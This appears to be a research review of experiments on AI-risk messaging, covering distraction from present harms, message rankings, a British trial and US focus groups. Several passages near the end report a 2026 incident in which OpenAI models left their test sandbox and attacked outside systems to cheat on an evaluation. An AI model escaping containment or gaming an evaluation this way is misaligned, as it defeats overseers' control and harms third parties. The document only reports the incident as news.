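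The researchers changed their questions between studies. Study 1 measured what they call capability by asking, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. That wording combines two ideas, since someone may think AI is capable of causing a problem but will never cause it. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately about likelihood (will this happen within ten years?) and impact (how significant would it be if it did?), both on a scale of 1 to 10. Study 3 used all three measures, with capability rated on both the 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 scales. In the first two studies each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, and in the third each person rated them all.

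The three questions measure people's judgments about a risk. They don't measure worry, which is what most people mean when they talk about distraction.

### What the extinction headlines changed

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3 on a 1 to 5 scale, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On the 1 to 10 scale in Study 3, the rise was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The article gives no figures for whether the headlines made an existential catastrophe seem more likely or more serious, so the capability ratings are the only published numbers supporting its claim that such headlines raise concern about catastrophe.

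The next table shows all the estimates in the article's text of how the existential headlines affected ratings of present harms. The last column is this report's reconstruction from Hoes and Gilardi's estimates and unadjusted p-values, using a method explained below.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Unadjusted p | Adjusted p | 95% interval (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
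| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 | 0.05 to 0.31 at widest |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 | −0.18 to 0.32 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 | −0.71 to −0.13 at widest |
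| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.18 to 0.40 |

Six of the seven changes were increases, the opposite of what distraction would produce. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, and that result held after the correction. This looks like carry-over from the extinction warnings, but the effect was smaller and the evidence weaker in Study 3. Reading any AI news might also have produced the effect, since the control group read none.

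### Why 69 hypotheses call for adjusted p-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. With that threshold, when there is no effect, about one test in twenty will still come out significant.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If the headlines had no effect, 69 tests would still have produced three or four "significant" results on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would have been 97%. Adjusted p-values account for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The researchers used a milder method, but it still raises the p-value for likelihood in Study 2 from 0.03 to 0.37.

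The correction reduces false positives but makes it easier to miss a real effect. That tradeoff is reasonable in most research, where the researcher claims to have found an effect. Here the main conclusion is that distraction did not occur, and a strict correction makes that conclusion easier to reach. The researchers also registered distraction as a hypothesis for all three studies, rather than picking it out of the 69 results afterwards. The unadjusted p-values therefore deserve some weight too.

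This matters most for the one result that favours the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the 1 to 10 scale. The unadjusted p-value is below 0.005. The adjusted one is 0.051, just over the conventional 0.05 threshold, but 0.049 would have been almost the same evidence.

Study 3 is a better reason for doubt, because it used the same question and found a rise of 0.11. If the true effect were the same in both studies, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred, so something besides chance may explain it. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Participants also rated one statement of each kind in Study 2 but all of them in Study 3. The article's text doesn't give separate results for Britain, so we can't tell whether the change in Study 2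 came from British readers. The Study 2 result may also have been a fluke, which is less surprising among so many tests.

Even if the fall was real, people may not have cared less about present harms. Someone who has just read five headlines about human extinction may reserve the 10 for extinction and give job losses a 7 instead of an 8, while feeling just as strongly about job losses as before. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. Ratings of impact are especially prone to it because they measure perceived size, which people judge by comparison.

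### How large a distraction effect could the studies have missed?

A study can fail to find an effect that exists. The effect sizes that a null result rules out depend on its precision, which readers can calculate from the published figures.

The impact rating in Study 3, for example, has an estimate of 0.11 and an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which puts the estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore 0.11 divided by 0.755, or about 0.15. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.18 to 0.40. This calculation assumes that Hoes and Gilardi used an ordinary test of a regression coefficient, and it is approximate because the published figures are rounded.

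Study 3 is therefore hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.18 points on a 1 to 10 scale, or 2% of its range. It is compatible with a fall of 0.1 or a rise of 0.3. With a standard error of 0.15, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.41 points, but only about a 28% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Study 3 was therefore likely to detect a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but likely to miss one half that size.

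Averaging the two impact estimates with equal weight gives a fall of about 0.16, with an interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.05. The average leans slightly towards distraction but is compatible with no effect. Averaging also makes sense only if the studies measure the same thing, which the gap between their results makes doubtful.

The capability ratings allow a test of a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which people have a fixed amount of concern about AI, so any rise in concern about existential risk means an equal fall in concern about present harms. In Study 3, ratings of AI's capability for existential harm rose by 0.31 on the 1 to 10 scale, so ratings of its capability for present harm should have fallen by 0.31. They rose by 0.14 (interval −0.11 to 0.39). This counts strongly against one-for-one displacement, but a smaller fall, up to about a third of the rise in existential harm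 ratings, remains possible. These proportions are rough because the 0.31 rise is itself uncertain (interval about 0.01 to 0.61).

That uncertainty also limits what we can conclude from the null result. If five headlines raise concern about extinction only a little, they probably won't displace much concern about anything else. A campaign that persuaded millions of people that extinction was near might affect their other concerns even if these headlines did not.

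Hoes and Gilardi say outright in the title, introduction and discussion of their article that extinction warnings do not distract people from AI's present harms. In the results, they say only that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Their data support this weaker claim better. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones, which also fits the data.

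In the same release, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. They did rate present harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is odd if taken literally, since one outcome is human extinction. Respondents can't express on a 1 to 10 scale that extinction would be a million times worse than a biased hiring tool. People may also worry a great deal about a catastrophe they think is unlikely within ten years, as many do about house fires.

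Some former critics had already changed their minds. When the article came out, Arvind Narayanan called it a good opportunity to admit he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, and not because of this study.

### What the present-harm headlines did

A campaigner who wants to begin with deepfakes and end with extinction would find it more useful to know whether headlines about present harms change how people see existential risk. The design can test this, because one group read only headlines about present harms and then also rated the statements about existential risk. The article charts that group's average ratings from Study 3, but its text gives no estimate of the effect. Hoes and Gilardi deposited their data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers can calculate it.

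The result on distraction doesn't show how headlines about present harms affect concern about extinction. Even if extinction headlines leave concern about present harms unchanged, headlines about present harms might reduce concern about extinction, for instance by persuading readers that AI's real problems are familiar ones such as bias and fraud. Or they might increase that concern by making AI seem badly controlled in general.

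Even a precise estimate would only partly test a linking message. Each group read one kind of headline, so nobody read both kinds or an argument that one kind of harm leads to the other. Responses from the present-harm group could show whether concern spreads on its own, as affect generalization predicts, but not whether a speaker can make it spread by explaining the connection.

### Outcomes without published results

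Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies. Two of these were whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they signed a petition. Study 2 added support for AI governance and policies. Study 3 dropped the petition and policy measures to concentrate on capability, likelihood and impact. The article's text gives no results for the dropped measures from the earlier studies, so the published figures cover perceptions of present harms and existential risk, but not willingness to act or policy support.

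The list of 19 includes two other outcomes that bear directly on distraction. One is a set of rankings of the risks, by impact in the first study and by likelihood as well in the second. Rankings are closer than ratings to what critics fear, because people can rate every risk a 9 but have to choose between risks when they rank them, as a legislature or a newspaper does. According to the text, present harms remained people's top priorities after they had read about extinction, but it gives no estimates for the rankings.

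The other outcome is how important people consider societal issues besides AI. If extinction warnings made people care less about issues such as housing or health care, that would also be distraction, but almost nobody in the 2023 dispute discussed this kind. The article gives no estimate for this outcome either.

### Who took part, what they read and when

People on Prolific are not representative of the public. A commenter on *Paper Summary*, an online digest of Alexia Georgiadis's research on how American and Dutch audiences respond to warnings about AI and extinction, advises against drawing conclusions from Prolific data without reweighting them. The commenter describes the raw panel as quite liberal and quite educated, and says that 74% of it voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology, which addresses the liberal skew but not obviously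 the education skew. Random assignment still makes the comparisons between groups fair, but it is unclear whether people who seldom read or answer surveys online would respond in the same way.

Reading five headlines is also brief exposure. The 89 Harvard attendees in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had much longer exposure, and their estimates of existential risk moved much further. But that survey had no control group, and one of its two authors is Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The finding also concerns only existential risk, so it doesn't show whether the attendees became more or less concerned about deepfakes.

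Distraction could be strongest among people who have made extinction their cause. A *Washington Post* article that Price discusses quoted critics who said such people obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". Experiments in which paid members of the public read five headlines provide almost no evidence on whether this is true of activists, researchers or students who have reorganised their careers around one risk.

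Participants also answered straight after reading, and the questionnaire named the present harms, so a question about AI and job losses reminded them of job losses. People don't get that reminder in ordinary life. If extinction coverage fills the news for a month, they may think about AI and jobs less often, yet rate the danger just as highly whenever a pollster asks. Research on COVID-19 and climate change suggested this pattern, in which people pay less attention to an issue but remain as concerned about it. To detect it, researchers would have to ask an open question, such as what worries people most about AI, some days or weeks later. That would measure salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important.

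The fieldwork is also more than two years old. In early 2024 it was reasonable to call existential risk narratives "largely speculative", as Hoes and Gilardi do. Since then, newspapers have covered the deaths of teenagers who confided in chatbots, and an OpenAI model has escaped its sandbox and hacked others. Readers may now find extinction headlines more believable. If such headlines have become more powerful, repeating the experiment would test displacement better. Readers may also have come to see present harms and loss of control as parts of one problem, in which case concern about one would be more likely to carry over to the other. No other team appears to have repeated the experiment, so there is no direct evidence on whether either change has happened.

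### Later evidence on policy support and petitions

Other experiments have measured the outcomes missing from the published results, but with different messages. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes a survey experiment in which 1,200 Americans read either nothing or one of three articles on AI risk. All three articles said that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might become extremely powerful, but one was fearful, one was hopeful and one mixed the two tones. All three raised perceived risk and support for regulating AI. The fearful article raised perceived risk most, while the hopeful one raised support for regulation most, partly because its readers became more confident that regulation would work. The fearful article had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

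Warnings about existential risk can raise support for policy, though the most frightening message does not always win the most support. The experiment varied only the tone of such a warning, so we can't tell from it whether the support came at the expense of measures against present harms.

The best evidence on petitions concerns jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment conducted in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced fictitious political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, while a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered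 it by 2.6.

However, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education policies, and by similar amounts. This supports the doubt about a control group that reads nothing, because making people think about AI for a few minutes can change their answers, whatever the text says. An experiment on distraction would be more convincing if its control group read something equally long on an unrelated subject and if researchers also compared the extinction headlines with the other AI headlines.

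Participants could then choose one of three petitions matching the statements and, at the end of the survey, follow a link to sign it on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% of the sample did. Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement lowered the share willing to sign by about 3 percentage points. A message can therefore raise demand for government action while making people less willing to act themselves, as the balanced statement did.

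The order of preference also changed when people actually signed. In the control group, slightly more people said they would sign the pessimistic petition (17%) than the balanced one (16%). Among people in all groups who did sign, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one. Battiston and colleagues would have missed this change if they had recorded only stated intentions, as most message tests do.

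## Experiments that compare present-harm messages with extinction messages

Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments leave open whether campaigners with room for only one message should use it on extinction or on a harm that people already recognise. Two studies, one in the United States and one in Britain, have compared such messages, and extinction came last in both. Extinction messages still usually raise concern when researchers test them on their own, so they can have some effect even if other messages do better.

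### How Americans ranked 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which messages would make them most likely to act. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The messages within a theme used different tactics. Some stated a risk outright, some appealed to what other people think, and some told a story in a single sentence.

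The researchers used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. This is easier than ranking 18 messages, and it avoids a problem with rating scales, where many people rate nearly everything highly.

The simplest way to turn the picks into a score is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

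With 1,063 people each answering 15 questions, every message appeared about 3,540 times. If people picked a message about layoffs as the most compelling 1,239 times and as the least compelling 531 times, its score would be (1,239 − 531) / 3,540 = +0.20. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling scores zero. Each question produces one "most" and one "least", so the 18 scores average about zero, and one message's score can rise only if others fall.

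Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children scored nearly as high. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, with existential risk doing worst. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the lowest theme across all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

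Two of the present harms, inequality and mental health, scored below weapons of mass destruction, which is a catastrophic risk, so present harms did not consistently beat future ones. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worry about global security helped the weapons messages, which did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The survey ran just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear missile heading for the United States, so the film's streaming audience can't explain the result. Perhaps people respond to dangers they can already picture, whether or not AI has caused them yet. If so, a campaigner who wants to talk about catastrophe could start with an attack using weapons that AI helped to design, and mention extinction later or not at all.

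Each message was shown so many times that chance alone would shift its score by only about 0.02 in either direction, or somewhat more because each person's picks resemble one another. Wording matters more, since only three messages represent each theme. One mental health message, in which the speaker calls AI a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did badly enough to lower the theme's average, and the other two together averaged zero. Another writer might have found a better line about therapy, and perhaps about extinction. The messages about children were the most consistent, so their success depends least on any one sentence.

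The researchers also have a stake in the subject. Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies which parts of the public would act on AI risk. Jai Bhambra works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want public pressure for rules that would reduce AI risks, including catastrophic ones, and in a footnote they count themselves among the people moved to action by early warnings of "mortal danger". They have no obvious motive to make extinction messages do badly, but they do have a motive to find a message that does well, because the paper recommends a strategy. A test that only ranks messages will always put one first.

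### What a ranking leaves out

MaxDiff scores have no baseline because everyone in the survey saw the messages, so the scores can't show whether the best message changes anyone's mind or whether the worst one puts people off. The invented figures below show how three messages might change the share of people who sign a petition, in percentage points, compared with people who read no message.

| Message | If every message helps | If only jobs helps much | If extinction backfires |
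|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +12 | +4 | +4 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | +9 | +1 | +1 |
| Extinction | +6 | 0 | −5 |

The three messages rank in the same order in every column, but the advice to a campaigner would differ. In the first column, the extinction message is decent, though the other two are better. A speaker who explains it well, or whose audience has heard enough about jobs, could sensibly use it. In the last column, the same speaker would lose signatures by mentioning extinction at all.

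The format may also make the extinction message do worse than it would in ordinary life, where people seldom read four rival slogans at once. A sentence about the end of humanity looks remote beside one about a child's safety. Averages also don't show which people each message reaches. If the extinction message moves a small group that messages about jobs and children do not, a campaign that drops it loses that group, even though the message ranks last overall.

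Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do poorly, as the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues showed. Focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues gave reason to doubt their winning message. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

The survey also didn't ask about policy, which is a larger gap for anyone who wants to use present harms to build support for policy on catastrophic risk. Someone who finds a message about layoffs compelling may want retraining grants and have no opinion on testing powerful models. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that present concerns can lead to broad regulation, but their ranking is evidence only about people's concerns.

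### A trial in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, came closer to measuring behaviour in a preregistered trial published in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back charitable projects, the Lab had planned studies in both Britain and the United States, each with eight groups. It gave job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk as examples of harms to test. The planned measures ranged from stated intentions to real steps such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

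Environmental harms scored highest on the Lab's index of willingness to act, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harms to relationships 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. Andrew Ng's *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), which appears to describe the same trial, also lists AI-enabled warfare among the themes that resonated better than extinction.

The index compares the harms with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. If zero stands for people who read about no harm, the extinction text had an effect, about a seventh as large as that of the environment text. If zero stands for something else, the score doesn't show that the extinction text had any effect. By the end, over a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with 3% in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, but the difference may come mostly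 from how easy signing was. The figure of over a quarter covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which harm produced the signatures.

The order in the middle of the ranking is probably unreliable. If the trial kept the eight groups in the proposal, each had about 430 people. Comparing two groups of that size will usually detect a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations, or about 8 percentage points in petition signing when a quarter of people sign. Smaller differences could easily be missed or appear in the wrong order. The gap between the top and bottom of the index is much less likely to be due to chance.

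The Lab also has ties to the climate movement, so critics might not be surprised that its environmental message did best. Its founder, James Özden, worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, its research covers climate protest as well as AI, and the Climate Emergency Fund is among its recent donors. Random assignment and preregistration limit how far such sympathies can affect a result, because the researchers can't choose who reads what or change their hypotheses afterwards. But they still write the texts, and a well-written page about water and electricity can beat a dull one about extinction even if the subject makes no difference.

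Even so, the two studies support each other, because extinction finished last in both despite their different countries, texts and methods. They agree less about jobs, which came first in the American study but well behind the environment in the British one. Trippenbach and colleagues included no environmental message, though, so nobody knows where one would have ranked.

### Harms that worry people and harms that move them

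A harm can worry many people without leading them to act. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In the British trial, however, relationships scored 38 on the index and jobs scored 58. The comparison is loose because the samples, questions and dates differ, but it suggests that opinion polls are a poor basis for choosing a campaign's message.

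People may see some harms as private matters, thinking that a person who loses a job can retrain and one who spends too long with a chatbot can stop. Approving a data center that uses a town's water is a public decision, and residents can petition the council or object before a deadline. This explanation also fits the focus groups in which Americans treated the threat to their jobs as their own responsibility, though neither study tested it.

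Harms to children seem to be an exception among relationship harms, perhaps because few people think a child should have to handle a manipulative chatbot alone. In the Seismic survey, 69% of parents worried about their child developing a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% worried about a friendship with one. In the American ranking, even people who are not parents put the messages on children second.

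Social Change Lab found that people tended to be more willing to act if they felt angry, sensed that the harm was arriving now, or were concerned for other people, especially those they felt responsible for. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The finding about timing partly contradicts Menon and Zhang's experiment, in which nearer dates for job losses generally did not make people more worried. This may be because Menon and Zhang changed the date of a forecast, while Social Change Lab's British participants judged whether a harm was already under way.

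These findings are correlations, even though the trial was randomised, because the researchers decided which harm people read about but not how angry they became. People already inclined to sign petitions may also anger easily. If anger does cause action, however, extinction messages are at a disadvantage, because people usually get angry when they can blame someone, and no one is yet to blame for an event that has not happened. A linking message could give them someone to blame by describing a company that ignored warnings about a present harm and is taking the same risks with more powerful systems.

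The harm that moved people most in the British study, damage to the environment, is poor evidence about catastrophic risk. A data center uses electricity and water whether or not the systems inside it will ever escape control, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1. Environmental damage and catastrophic risk are better linked through their shared cause and through policy. The race to build bigger models drives both data center construction and the danger, and limits on data centers would slow both. Campaigners who rely on this link will have to answer the suspicion that they never really cared about water use.

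Rankings of harms also change quickly. During the British study, a scandal broke over sexualised images that people made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In the week of heaviest coverage, anger about child safety rose sharply in participants' written answers. A trial in a different month might have ranked harms to children higher, and an incident in which an AI system evaded its developers might raise the ranking of loss of control.

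### When extinction is the only message

Several studies have tested messages about extinction or other catastrophes without comparing them with a message about present harms. Most found that the messages had some effect.

The survey experiment with 1,200 Americans has the strongest design of these studies. Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles all raised perceived risk and support for regulation, and the fearful and hopeful ones also made people more likely to look for more information about AI risks and to discuss them. These are modest forms of action, but unlike a ranking, they show that people who read such an article respond differently from people who read none. The experiment included no article about deepfakes or layoffs, so it doesn't show whether one would have had a larger effect.

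Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show both patterns at once, since extinction came second to present harms and still gained ground.

The Harvard survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found the most dramatic change, with the median estimate of existential risk rising from 50% to 70%. At the event, in March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, Soares's co-author on the survey, then spent about 35 minutes drawing out Soares's arguments and raising objections, for instance that models trained on human writing might be better at understanding human values. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

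The rise in the median from 50% to 70% overstates how much attendees' answers changed. They chose among seven ranges, such as "40–60%" and "60–80%", and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The median can therefore rise by 20 points when a few people whose answers are near the middle move up one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 54 gave the same range before and after, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

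The changes depended strongly on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row amounts to two people, so it may mean nothing. The pattern in the other rows fits the idea that the arguments themselves persuaded people, because those who had already heard them had less to learn. The same pattern could also arise if newcomers were quicker to agree with a confident speaker.

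Other features of the event make the survey a poor guide to the general public. Before the event began, 93% of attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, but only half gave before-and-after answers that researchers could match, and the results leave out anyone who left early or lost patience. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree with him, though the poll's anonymity would have reduced it. Attendees were also told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates both before and after the talk.

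The share of respondents who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, so most already held this opinion before the increase. The survey didn't ask whether respondents intended to take any action.

In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a roughly three-minute explainer about superintelligence. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% more supportive of regulation. But asking people whether a text has changed their minds encourages them to say yes, out of politeness or because they have just been thinking about it. Studies that ask the same question before and after, or that compare readers with non-readers, usually find smaller changes. The Harvard survey asked before and after, and 61% of its participants didn't change their answers.

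The amount of explanation may account for much of the difference between these studies and the rankings. Each extinction message in the American ranking was one sentence long. Anyone can see what went wrong when a child dies after talking to a chatbot, but one sentence about human extinction can't also explain how a computer program would kill everyone and why nobody would switch it off. Soares had an hour to address these questions. If this is right, extinction is a poor slogan but could be a reasonable subject for a lecture, a long article or a film. No study has tested the idea by giving comparable groups short and long versions of both kinds of message.

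### The telling as well as the theme

How a speaker tells a story also matters, although researchers disagree about how much. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about AI risk. The study found that every story raised concern, but stories about identifiable victims raised it more than stories told through statistics. Readers also found the victim stories more vivid, and a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, attributed the difference in concern to that vividness.

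Trippenbach and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their test, a message's theme mattered more than its tactic, and for jobs and children, messages that stated the risk did better than emotionally vivid storytelling. The therapist message, which told a story, was among the failures. The two findings may be compatible, because the three-country study gave people a whole story with a victim, while the American ranking gave them a single line from an unnamed speaker, without saying what happened to that person. One line may be too short for a reader to care about the speaker.

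Present harms have victims who can be identified, unlike extinction, and this is a reason to begin a message linking the two with a person who has been harmed. But the three-country study measured concern about AI risks in general, so a rise in its scores might come from more worry about scams or chatbots, with no change in worry about catastrophe.

### Advice from the FrameWorks Institute

Communicators who start with present harms still have to choose how to describe them. The FrameWorks Institute is an American non-profit that studies how people understand social issues. Its *Artificial Intelligence* describes a public torn between seeing AI as inevitable progress that will make life easier and seeing it as an autonomous force that threatens humanity, jobs and social life. The institute thinks both views hide the role of people in making and using AI.

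FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to distinguish AI from human intelligence and to explain people's role in designing, operating and using it, so that audiences see AI as something they can influence. It also recommends real-life examples of harm to communities, especially marginalised ones, to help people see AI as a social justice issue that needs a change in policy.

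This advice favors some linking messages over others. A speaker can say that the same companies that caused today's harm are now racing to build something more dangerous, which attributes the danger to people and gives the audience someone to regulate. Saying that a chatbot has already slipped out of its makers' control, and that the next one will do worse, comes closer to portraying AI as an unstoppable force, which the institute wants to avoid. If the institute is right, this second message could leave people frightened and passive.

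That is a difficulty for anyone who thinks loss of control is the main danger, because an accurate warning must say, in part, that machines may act against human wishes. The speaker can still point out that people chose to build those machines and can choose to stop. The success of the hopeful article in the experiment with 1,200 Americans is some evidence for this approach.

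## Tests of messages that join the two

The headline experiments and the rankings kept present harms and catastrophes in separate messages. The closest thing to a test of a message that joins them is a set of focus groups run by Engagious. The firm held one round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and another on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants reacted to a script in favour of safety rules and a rival techno-optimist script.

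Engagious expected that a speaker would have to start from what people already worry about, use the credibility this earned to bring up catastrophe, and then turn to regulation. The storyline it recommends after both rounds has four steps:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, privacy, and a feeling that AI is dehumanising.
2. An emerging problem: the OpenAI model that left its test environment.
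3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Government measures, on the grounds that the leading companies do not take safety seriously.

The six measures are government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, stronger export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centers. Someone might support the package only because they care about a local data center or worry about China, so support for it is weak evidence that a person fears a catastrophe.

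Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly. They preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation" because they mistrust bureaucracy. Liberals also liked the specific measures, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently. Some conservative men feared that domestic rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

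### From executives' warnings to an incident

The Round 1 script contained no incident. Engagious argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing. Conservatives did not, possibly because they distrust such messengers. Both camps backed the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, but the script failed to make the danger believable.

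On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth reports that observers saw the incident as the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared, and many called it a "warning shot". Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models did this to cheat on an evaluation.

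OpenAI's disclosure came a week before Round 1, so Engagious could in principle have used it then. Engagious explains that the full extent of the incident emerged only while the firm was rewriting the script. *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a 31 July notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, fits that explanation. It describes OpenAI's finding that the incident had reached more outside organisations than the company first reported.

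For Round 2, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the incident and why it was worrying. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Dangers that had seemed like conjecture or fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Most participants had not heard of the incident before their session, and many were horrified. Participants also began to mention films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

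### What else changed between the rounds

The incident was only one of several differences:

- Engagious dropped Musk, Altman and Amodei. Conservatives may have liked the new script better for that reason alone, whatever took the executives' place.
- The new script openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". Listeners who had been about to raise that objection heard the speaker raise it first. Engagious thinks this may also explain why people mentioned so many films.
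- In Round 1 the list of current problems included the claim that AI makes people dumber, which fell flat because users didn't think it was making *them* dumber. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, slightly more so among liberals. A stronger opening could have made people readier to accept what followed.
- The news moved on. In July, after the escape, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recounts. Over the same summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed data centers, moved to pause or restrict them.
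- The people may have changed. Engagious doesn't report whether anyone attended both rounds. Anyone who did had already heard one case for worrying about catastrophe, and if nobody did, the August groups may simply have been easier to persuade.

Engagious doesn't publish the size of its groups either. Suppose there were ten people in each, so forty in a round. A common rule for the smallest difference that a comparison will reliably detect, in standard deviations, is:

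smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ people in each group)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With forty people on each side, the formula gives 0.63 standard deviations, a very large effect for a persuasive message. The real threshold would be higher because people in a focus group hear one another, so their reactions aren't independent. If one person brings up *Terminator*, for example, that can affect how the other nine respond.

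Some effects are that large, and a change from disbelief to horror may have been one of them. But even a huge difference between July and August would not show what caused it. To find out, Engagious would have needed some August participants to hear the new script without the incident. A stronger opposing script would also have helped. Participants did not believe the techno-optimists' promises about health, food production and the economy, and Engagious itself calls many of that script's arguments weak. An opponent who pointed out how little damage the incident did would have been harder to beat.

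### Why jobs and children were not enough

When Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans to rank separate messages, those about jobs and children did best. Engagious also built its script on present concerns, but in Round 1 those concerns did not make catastrophe seem plausible, at least to conservatives, so people can care a lot about layoffs without concluding that AI might kill them.

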